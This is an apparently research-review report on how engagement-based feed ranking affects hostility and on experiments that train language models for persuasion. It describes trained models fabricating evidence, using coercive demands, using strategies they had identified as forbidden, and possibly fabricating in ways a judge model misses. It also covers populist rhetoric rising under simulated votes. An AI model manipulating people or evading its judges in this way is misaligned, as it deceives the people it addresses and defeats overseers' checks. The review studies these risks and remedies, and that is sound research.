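The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose a resident of the valley has two posts about water in her feed. One accuses the newcomers of stealing it, and the other lists the dates of pipe repairs.

| Prediction for this user | Weight | Angry post | Repair dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| Replies to it | 10 | 5% | 1% |
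| Shares it | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.69** | **0.30** |
| Would say she wants more posts like it | 0 | 30% | 70% |

She sees the angry post first, although she would rather see the one with the repair dates. Most of the angry post's score comes from the chance that she replies, and her reply might well be an objection. If the company gave likes, replies and shares equal weights of 1, the post with the repair dates would rank first, by 0.13 to 0.12. It would also rank first, by 1.00 to 0.99, if the company kept the original weights and gave the last row a weight of 1. But few users answer surveys, so the company would have to guess most of the answers.

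Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people choose, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement-based ranking treats revealed preferences as a guide to stated preferences.

### Out-group words and shares

Attacks on political opponents tend to spread. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. It counted words that referred to the other side, such as "Biden" or "liberal" in a Republican's post. Each additional word was associated with a 67% increase in shares, so a post that would normally get 100 shares would be expected to get 167 with one such word and about 279 with two.

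Negative words in general were associated with an increase of only 14%, and words that were both moral and emotional with one of 10%. Lewsey reports in *Slamming political rivals may be the most effective way to go viral* that words referring to the writer's own side made no significant difference. This is nearly the reverse of the survey experiments, in which praising the people won votes and blaming an elite gained nothing on average. The comparison is loose, since naming one's own party isn't the same as praising ordinary people.

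These figures are correlations. Politicians name their opponents most when there is a scandal or a big vote, and people might share posts about those events anyway. The platforms' algorithms may also have shown the attacks to more users, which would have increased shares even if no reader was keener to share them. The researchers got similar results with different lists of out-group words, so the pattern isn't just about Trump or a few other divisive names, but that check doesn't address either problem. The out-group here is also a rival party, so the study provides little evidence about blaming immigrants, which backfired in the European survey experiment.

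The tactic that spreads best can change within days. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side ordinarily predicted engagement best, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive after these events. A system that kept learning from recent engagement would presumably shift toward solidarity too, at least for a while.

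### What Twitter's algorithm added

An angry feed may reflect the user's choice of accounts rather than the ranking algorithm. To separate the two, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. They then showed each user both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, participants reported the emotions it expressed, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to a political out-group and how it made them feel about each side.

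Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to an out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. The algorithm's selections also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. The other side's share of political tweets rose from 11% to 16%, so the algorithm didn't produce these effects by isolating readers from opposing views.

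Overall, participants liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly better than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm was apparently better at finding entertainment than at finding political tweets people were glad to have read.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. It contained less anger and less hostility to out-groups than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained.

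Ranking posts by what users say they want, instead of by engagement, would do little to hinder a demagogue, because his followers, like other users, don't want to hear attacks on themselves. Milli and colleagues did find that when a person wanted several tweets equally, choosing the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without making the feed any less wanted. But they had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so it's hard to know how this would work on a whole platform.

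### Users who learn from likes

Ranking can also change what people write. Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users who got likes and shares for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. This feedback is the closest human parallel to training a language model on engagement, and it can work whether or not the writer decides to be angrier. But unlike a model in training, a person may post only a few times a day and has to consider how friends and perhaps an employer will react.

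People may also copy what they think is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled their feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favored their own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, and this overestimate statistically accounted for a greater intention to write similar posts themselves.

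On a real network, the effect on behavior was harder to find. In an experiment described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), Brady's team built its own feeds for Bluesky, which allows outsiders to do so. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 partisans used an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly.

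This result is consistent with the 2021 finding. The Bluesky experiment changed what participants saw but not what their followers saw, so it didn't change how much approval participants got for expressing outrage. It tested whether participants would imitate what they saw over two months, and they seem to have done so only weakly.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

An engagement-based feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, any of which could affect how readers feel. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied only users' exposure to hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed an extension that used a language model to flag political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support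 for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, while people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these shifts with three or more years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. That comparison makes the shifts sound larger than the raw figures do, and both margins of error nearly included zero. Users felt less angry and sad while scrolling if they saw fewer hostile posts, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on their emotions.

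The preprint reported no significant effect on engagement. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that, in the final version, users who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. A company would therefore have a reason to keep hostile posts if it measures engagement by time spent, but to demote them if it measures likes per post.

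In the same preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This may be because X's algorithm had already filtered out the hostile posts that would have gotten little engagement. Politics as a subject may also attract much of the engagement that people attribute to anger.

A larger experiment suggests that platforms don't always need hostility to keep people scrolling. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. One ranking promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the five rankings narrowed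 the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X.

So X could have had slightly less hostility and slightly more use at the same time, at least among people on desktop computers, the only devices the experiment covered. Participants did report somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. On Bluesky, by contrast, users of the less toxic feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed did.

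### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The main evidence against blaming the algorithms comes from experiments during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to test changes to people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. The changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed also reduced engagement, but none measurably changed polarization or political attitudes. If ranking for engagement makes people hate their opponents, removing it should have reduced that hostility at least a little.

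One reply is that Facebook wasn't using its normal algorithm for part of the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that after the election the company made temporary emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, so researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that was more restrictive than usual. That is a serious problem for their results on misinformation, but it is less clear that a few weeks of these changes could have hidden a large effect on polarization.

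Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*: switching an algorithm off doesn't undo what it did when it was on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

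The algorithm raised political activists' share of the feed from 22% to 27% and cut news organizations' share from 27% to 11%. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and would keep seeing those activists' posts if they later returned to a chronological feed. An experiment that starts by turning the algorithm off may therefore begin too late to detect this effect. However, the two groups had initially chosen different feeds and may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

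This explains Meta's results on political opinions better than its results on polarization. Even people who switched to X's algorithm didn't become more hostile to the other party. Piccardi and colleagues may have found a change in hostility because they targeted hostile posts directly. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, and it changes much else about the feed.

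None of these experiments could measure how a new ranking would affect what politicians and journalists write, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians went on writing for everyone else. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, both groups would have a reason to write differently, and Stray and colleagues expect this to reduce polarization further.

Facebook made a change of that kind in 2018, when it gave more weight to social interactions such as comments. The economist Fabrizio Germano and his coauthors found that political polarization and ideological extremism in Italy increased afterward. That fits the argument about incentives, though other events in Italian politics that year may have contributed. The effects of feeds on hostility measured so far are a couple of degrees at most, and the claim that the full effect is much larger rests mainly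 on theory.

### From ranking posts to writing them

Holding attention and changing minds are different outcomes. Meta's chronological feed reduced engagement without changing opinions, and on X the alternative rankings increased time spent while making partisans slightly less hostile. Many people who share an attack on Biden presumably disliked him already, so the post can spread widely and persuade almost nobody. A system rewarded for shares would still learn to write such posts. Attention can lead to persuasion later, as it seems to have done when X users started following activists, but rewarding engagement does not particularly favor activists who persuade over those who only entertain.

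Evidence about feeds applies best to models that write public posts, because the audience and the measure of success are the same. Even then, a model might not get the same engagement as a politician for the same words. A congressman's attack on the other party reaches followers who trust him and want to show their support, and an unknown account may not have such followers. Share counts also depend on both readers' tastes and whom the algorithm shows a post to, so a model that learned from them might write more attacks than it would if it learned from readers' tastes alone.

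A private chatbot is less like a feed because only the user can respond. An angry public post can earn replies from the people it insults, but a chatbot that insults its user is likely to drive him away. For chatbots that learn from users' ratings, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences is probably a better guide than Twitter's own. That feed left out attacks on readers' own side but kept attacks on their opponents.

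## What training does to a language model's rhetoric

Training can change what a language model writes. Researchers can observe this by training a model on a chosen objective and comparing its texts from before and after. The objectives they have tried include simulated votes and likes, real people's changes of opinion, and a simulated juror's verdict.

### Training on simulated votes

For the election task in *Moloch's Bargain*, first released in October 2025, El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the method described earlier, in which simulated voters choose between speeches based on a candidate's biography. The candidates had run for Congress, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the 20 voters. One copy of each model learned only from the winning speeches, and another also learned from the voters' comments. The researchers told the models to be as compelling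 as possible without departing from the biography.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then read speeches for 1,024 candidates who hadn't appeared in training. It judged whether each speech used charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken."

| Populist share of speeches | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| After training on winning speeches | 30.0% | 24.5% |
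| After training on winning speeches and comments | 29.9% | 25.0% |

In one example, the untrained model introduced the candidate as a father of three and a "powerful defender of our Constitution." After training on winning speeches, it described him as running "to stand strong against the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution." The new version adds an enemy and a threat. It isn't populist in the strict sense, because it presents the progressive left as a rival camp rather than a corrupt elite. The GPT-4o question about charged language evidently covered several tactics.

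Some of the combative language may also have come from the candidates. One biography in the data included promises to fight regulations that were "crushing small businesses" and to challenge the way Washington works. A model could become more populist by picking out such lines more often, without inventing anything.

The increases suggest that the simulated voters only mildly preferred populist speeches. If training made each model match the winning speeches exactly, a populist speech would have beaten a non-populist one about 58% of the time for Qwen and 54–56% for Llama. The match was probably imperfect, which would mean the preference was stronger. In survey experiments on real people, the average effect of full populist appeals is equivalent to a 54% win rate.

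### Checking the numbers

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote gain is from Llama and the other two figures are from Qwen. Llama's populist rhetoric rose by 8.5%. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in vote share, and its 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric is an increase of just 3.3 percentage points. The revised paper puts the average rise in populist rhetoric at 9.8%. The original average was too low because it included the untrained models, whose change is zero by definition.

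El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. Populist language rose again for both models and both kinds of training, by 19.3% on average. However, the untrained Llama model used populist language in 20.9% of its speeches, compared with 23.0% in the first experiment, although neither audience had influenced it. A gap of 2 points can therefore arise without any training, and Llama's increase in the first experiment was no larger. Still, chance alone would probably not produce increases in all eight comparisons, even though some share a baseline.

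The researchers checked the populism detector on 20 speeches. It flagged all ten that human annotators considered populist, but also two of the ten that they didn't. If it wrongly flags 20% of all non-populist speeches, only about 8% of the untrained Qwen model's speeches were populist, rising to 12% or 13% after training. The relative increase would then be larger than in the uncorrected figures. But ten speeches are far too few to establish the error rate, so the true share of populist speeches is unknown.

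The disinformation results are less consistent. With the original audience, the share of speeches containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. With the demographic audience, the average change was zero. In a separate task, the models wrote social media posts about news articles, and simulated users chose which post to "like." The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

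"Disinformation" here meant any number that didn't appear in the source text. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. This is a careless error, but it is very different from a demagogue's lie about an enemy. The detector would also flag a true number that the model had learned elsewhere.

### The limits of simulated audiences

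The voters who judged the speeches were personas played by GPT-4o-mini, not humans. The prompt told the model to immerse itself in the character and then vote. The original 20 personas came from a dataset of film characters, and the examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou tested whether their results in the sales task, where the models wrote product descriptions, carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants chose between descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models, and preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices. Simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. The two rates are close, but the test covered only 49 products. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, which overstates its precision because the same people and products appear many times.

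Some broader evidence supports simulation. El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript by Luke Hewitt and three others in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. A model with a correlation that high is good at telling stronger messages from weaker ones, but it could still exaggerate all the effects or misjudge a particular tactic.

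Errors in how a simulated audience responds to a particular tactic become more serious when a model is trained on that audience. If simulated voters slightly overrate scapegoating, a survey researcher gets a slightly wrong answer, but a model trained on those voters will scapegoat more and more. El and Zou mention that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style, and that real people could use outside knowledge to catch and punish fabrications. Simulated people may also be more stereotyped than real ones. If a simulated farmer is defined mostly by occupation, "they are coming for farmers like us" will work better on the simulation than on actual farmers.

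The simulated voters also mostly lacked party loyalty, since the demographic voters had no party and film characters rarely have one. They could react only to how the speech sounded. Among real voters, an attack on the progressive left would please many Republicans and put off many Democrats, so its effect on the vote would depend on the district.

### Training on real changes of opinion

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided these problems by measuring real people's opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in their experiments, which covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. The consent form warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine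 minutes on average.

The researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, so that they would copy what had worked, had no significant effect on persuasion. The other method was the best-of-*n* selection described earlier, here using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates.

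Choosing replies this way added 2.3 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points. According to the preprint, it raised the effect of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. El and Zou used the same Llama model, so a campaign wouldn't need a leading company's best system to get most of this effect.

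To find out which kinds of argument worked, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The plain prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for stories, evidence that other people agreed, or a mix of techniques from British parliamentary debates. The most successful prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. The second-best prompt beat the plain one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which bases the argument on the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, are well-known techniques, but both did worse than the plain prompt.

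These results suggest that a model can persuade people without finding their emotional weak points. Personal information about users also helped little, as noted earlier. The best predictor of persuasion was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, they randomized the prompts rather than the claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make a model sound more confident or better prepared.

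More claims also meant more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for facts, it made over 25 claims per conversation, and fact-checking rated 62% of them accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

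The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked for facts in the usual way. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims predicted no additional persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies may occur because a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

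None of the eight prompts included instructions to scapegoat, frighten or flatter, so the experiment doesn't show that facts persuade better than a demagogue's methods. The reward model scored whatever the persuading model wrote, so it could have given higher scores to frightening or accusatory replies. The researchers analyzed claims and their accuracy but not blame or fear, so nobody knows whether blame or fear increased.

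A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests that a developer's ordinary training can make a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained them to show which objective was responsible.

### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

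A model can also learn persuasion by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, released in October 2026, tested this in mock trials. The researchers, from Microsoft and Princeton, took 1,221 cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

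μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and μ₃ is the probability after the third turn. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could count anything else the prosecutor presented as evidence as a fabrication.

A stubborn juror started at a 10% probability of conviction. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by 49 points. After 100 steps of training, the model raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't practiced, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving a patient nutrition advice.

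Prosecutors also became pushier, using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief." The researchers class this as coercion, though it is much milder than a threat. The line would sound odd to a human jury, but it suits a language model that has to report its belief as a number after every turn, so the prosecutors may have been learning how to persuade this particular juror.

Training on a harder audience led to more falsehood. The 4-billion-parameter model used false information in 73% of trials after practicing on a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials after practicing on the stubborn one. The real evidence may have been enough to sway someone undecided but not someone firmly opposed. If people respond similarly, a campaign system trained on the candidate's opponents would learn to fabricate more than one trained on undecided voters.

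Some of these fabrications weren't lies in the ordinary sense. The researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims about the case were true. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same false claims, and models made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial. This resembles Roberts-Miller's point that a demagogue can be sincere, since a model can disregard the truth without keeping track of what is true.

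The researchers compared 8,800 trials to see which of the prosecutors' strategies were associated with the juror voting to convict. After adjusting for the case and the prompt, they found that misrepresentation, coercive demands and false information were among the most strongly associated. Logical argument was also associated with conviction.

The British participants, by contrast, were no more persuaded when a model had instructions to fabricate. This suggests that simulated audiences may reward fabrication more than people do, although a criminal trial differs from a chat about policy. If so, training a model on simulated listeners could make it more dishonest without making it any better at persuading the public.

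### Propaganda on request

The selection formula implies that training can only amplify what a model already writes some of the time, so it matters how readily models produce demagogic language. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write propaganda articles on topics taken from 1,000 news articles, including Saudi oil production and the Brexit negotiations. A classifier trained on human propaganda labeled 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, 99% of Mistral's and 77% of Llama's. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request.

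Jose and colleagues then compared how often the models and human propagandists used specific techniques. All three models used more emotionally loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than the humans did. GPT-4o appealed to fear four times as often as the humans, and Mistral twice as often. But none of the models called people names more often than the humans did, and Llama and Mistral did so much less often. Safety training may have discouraged insults more than appeals to fear.

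The counts are rough because the software analyzed one sentence at a time and flagged phrases such as "our state" even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake. The experiment shows only what these models write when someone asks for propaganda, and it didn't test whether the articles persuaded anyone. Still, the models can clearly produce plenty of appeals to fear and group loyalty, which training could amplify.

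### Which tactics grew under which objective

| Objective or instruction | Falsehood | Blame, fear and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Win simulated votes | Rose with one audience, no average change with the other | Populist language rose with both audiences |
| Win simulated likes | With the original audience, rose for Qwen and fell for Llama | Not measured |
| Change real people's opinions | Rose slightly in open models | Not measured |
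| Convince a simulated juror | Rose sharply | Coercive language rose |
| Write propaganda | Not measured, but exaggeration exceeded human levels | Fear exceeded human levels in two models, name-calling in none |

Falsehood is the most common result, and it can be explained without politics: none of these objectives included a term for truth, and a model that can invent facts has more claims to choose from. But falsehood is also the easiest tactic for researchers to count, because they can check claims against a biography or a list of evidence. Fear and scapegoating might prove just as common if more researchers looked for them.

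Models attacked an out-group in tasks that called for opponents. An election is a contest between sides, and propaganda more or less requires an enemy, but a juror deciding whether one man committed murder has no out-group to resent. Training a model to sell watches or win court cases may therefore make it dishonest without making it demagogic in other ways, while training it to win votes can also reward blaming an out-group.

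These experiments reveal little about praise of the people, flattery of the listener or demands for personal loyalty. The Old Bailey researchers looked for 42 strategies in every trial, but their main results on how training changed the prosecutors cover only the 11 they considered misaligned, which don't include flattery. Flattery would be more likely to appear in chatbots that companies train on users' ratings.

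None of these experiments trained a model on real people's clicks, time spent or return visits. The closest was El and Zou's social media task, which left out the angry replies that can help hostile posts on real platforms. A better test could build on *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India, and examined whether a model's manipulative cues were associated with changes in what participants believed and did. Running the same tests on a model before and after training it for engagement would show whether it became more manipulative and whether people responded.

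### How well the remedies work

Instructing a model not to mislead or manipulate is the easiest remedy to apply, but the least reliable. El and Zou's models did not always stay faithful to the facts, even though they had instructions to do so. Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to produce propaganda, then asked it for some. The classifier labeled 99% of the results as propaganda, the same rate as without the instruction. In the Old Bailey experiment, a list of forbidden strategies initially reduced their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but this effect faded as training continued. The models sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden in their written reasoning and then used it anyway.

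Training on good examples works better, at least at first. Jose and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on pairs of articles about the same topic, one propagandistic and one not. The most effective method, ORPO, makes the acceptable article more probable and the propaganda less probable. It cut the share of propaganda from 77% to 10%, and human readers agreed that nearly all the articles they checked were free of propaganda. Training the model only to imitate the acceptable articles cut the share to 14%, and a third method, DPO, cut it to 28%.

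However, nobody then rewarded these models for winning votes or changing minds. In the Old Bailey experiment, the researchers first trained prosecutor models on honest arguments, but the models drifted back toward dishonest strategies once conviction was the only reward. A model that has learned to avoid propaganda would probably start producing it again if a campaign trained it further to win votes.

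Changing the reward is more durable. In the Old Bailey study, the reward fell by 0.3 for every forbidden strategy a prosecutor used, equivalent to losing 30 points of the juror's belief. After 200 training steps, the use of these strategies had fallen by more than half. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced their use by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one.

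The penalty also limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Training with the penalty alone increased their effect on the juror by about 26–27%. Training without safeguards had increased the smaller model's effect by about 76% and more than doubled the larger one's. Adding the honest examples restored some of the lost persuasiveness, particularly for the larger model. The penalty reduced coercive language more than it reduced falsehood and distortion.

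These reductions may be smaller than they appear, because the same language model imposed the penalties and counted the violations afterward. A prosecutor that learned to fabricate in ways the judge missed would have avoided the penalties and kept its violation count low. Shapira and colleagues also warned about this problem, which an independent judge or a sample of human readers could check for.

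After training to recognize fabrications, the prosecutor models identified false evidence almost perfectly when asked, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The reward still depended only on the juror's belief, so the models weren't rewarded for applying what they had learned.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive. When they fine-tuned open models on successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. A campaign worried about fact-checkers might choose this method, but one that cared only about changing opinions would choose the reward model instead.

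Companies can also refuse to train models for political purposes. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job but accepted the sales and social media tasks. That safeguard doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, such as Qwen and Llama. A training run on one of them took El and Zou an hour or two on one graphics processor, which a local campaign could easily afford.

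## How strongly AI persuades compared with human campaigners

Most political campaigning changes very few votes, so AI doesn't have to be very persuasive to outdo it. Expert persuaders are harder to beat, and a popular leader might be harder still.

### What ordinary campaigns achieve

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 campaign ads on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential race. On average, watching a campaign ad instead of a car insurance ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved their voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Ads that attacked an opponent worked about as well as ads that promoted a candidate.

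Those participants had just watched the ad because the survey required it. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 experiments on real campaigns, covering mail, phone calls and home visits. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Campaigns often persuaded people many months ahead, but the effect faded before election day, and the same methods usually failed closer to the election. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found that ads viewed more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on precinct results.

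Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most can follow their party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow.

Deep canvassing, which uses long conversations about a voter's own views, has a better record. Field experiments by Broockman and Kalla in 2016 and 2020 found lasting reductions in prejudice. The experiments measured attitudes toward groups of people rather than votes, so they don't contradict the estimate of zero. They also show that skilled people can change minds in conversation, so canvassers are a natural comparison for a chatbot.

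### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and human experts persuade people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Some of its researchers had earlier worked on the large British study of 707 political issues.

In the first three of the researchers' four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a text conversation, on the same 0–100 scale as in the earlier study. A computer randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human who argued for the policy. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the persuasive effect is the difference from that group.

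The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to rely on information. In the first two experiments, they moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points.

The researchers gave their human persuaders strong incentives. Fifty-six were elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000, with a bonus for every conversation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 less than AI did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than AI. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, 8.2 less than AI. Even the best performers from a tournament of 1,154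 such workers were 5.6 points behind AI.

These gaps come from an analysis of all three experiments together, which puts AI's effect at about 13 points. In the experiment that tested the debaters, AI led them by 6.0 points.

The researchers found no sign that the human average hid a few exceptionally persuasive people. The best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, but the estimation method pulls each person's result toward the group average, so it could understate a rare talent. Without this adjustment, three of 318 individual results were significantly above AI's average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

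The format favored AI because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, and canvassers who usually talk to people face to face had to type. The result therefore applies to live text conversations between strangers. Nobody has yet run the same comparison in door-to-door canvassing.

An earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who couldn't afford college. Each raised support for letting such students pay in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, a newer model was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign ads on three issues, and by one measure it was slightly less persuasive.

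Newer models and the amount of text the AI wrote may each explain part of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials for canvassers and told it to listen, show compassion and build rapport. In their first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words in an entire conversation, while the AI systems that beat the debaters averaged 294 words per reply.

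### Why AI won

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas AI replied in under a second. To see whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write replies about as long as the debaters' and delayed each reply by about the time a debater would have taken.

They also coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what AI would have written at any point. Afterward, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, to 9.7, an increase that could be due to chance. Unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points, while AI whose replies were slowed and shortened tied with them.

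The restrictions cut AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much. This suggests that AI's advantage came more from the information it provided than from its rapport with participants.

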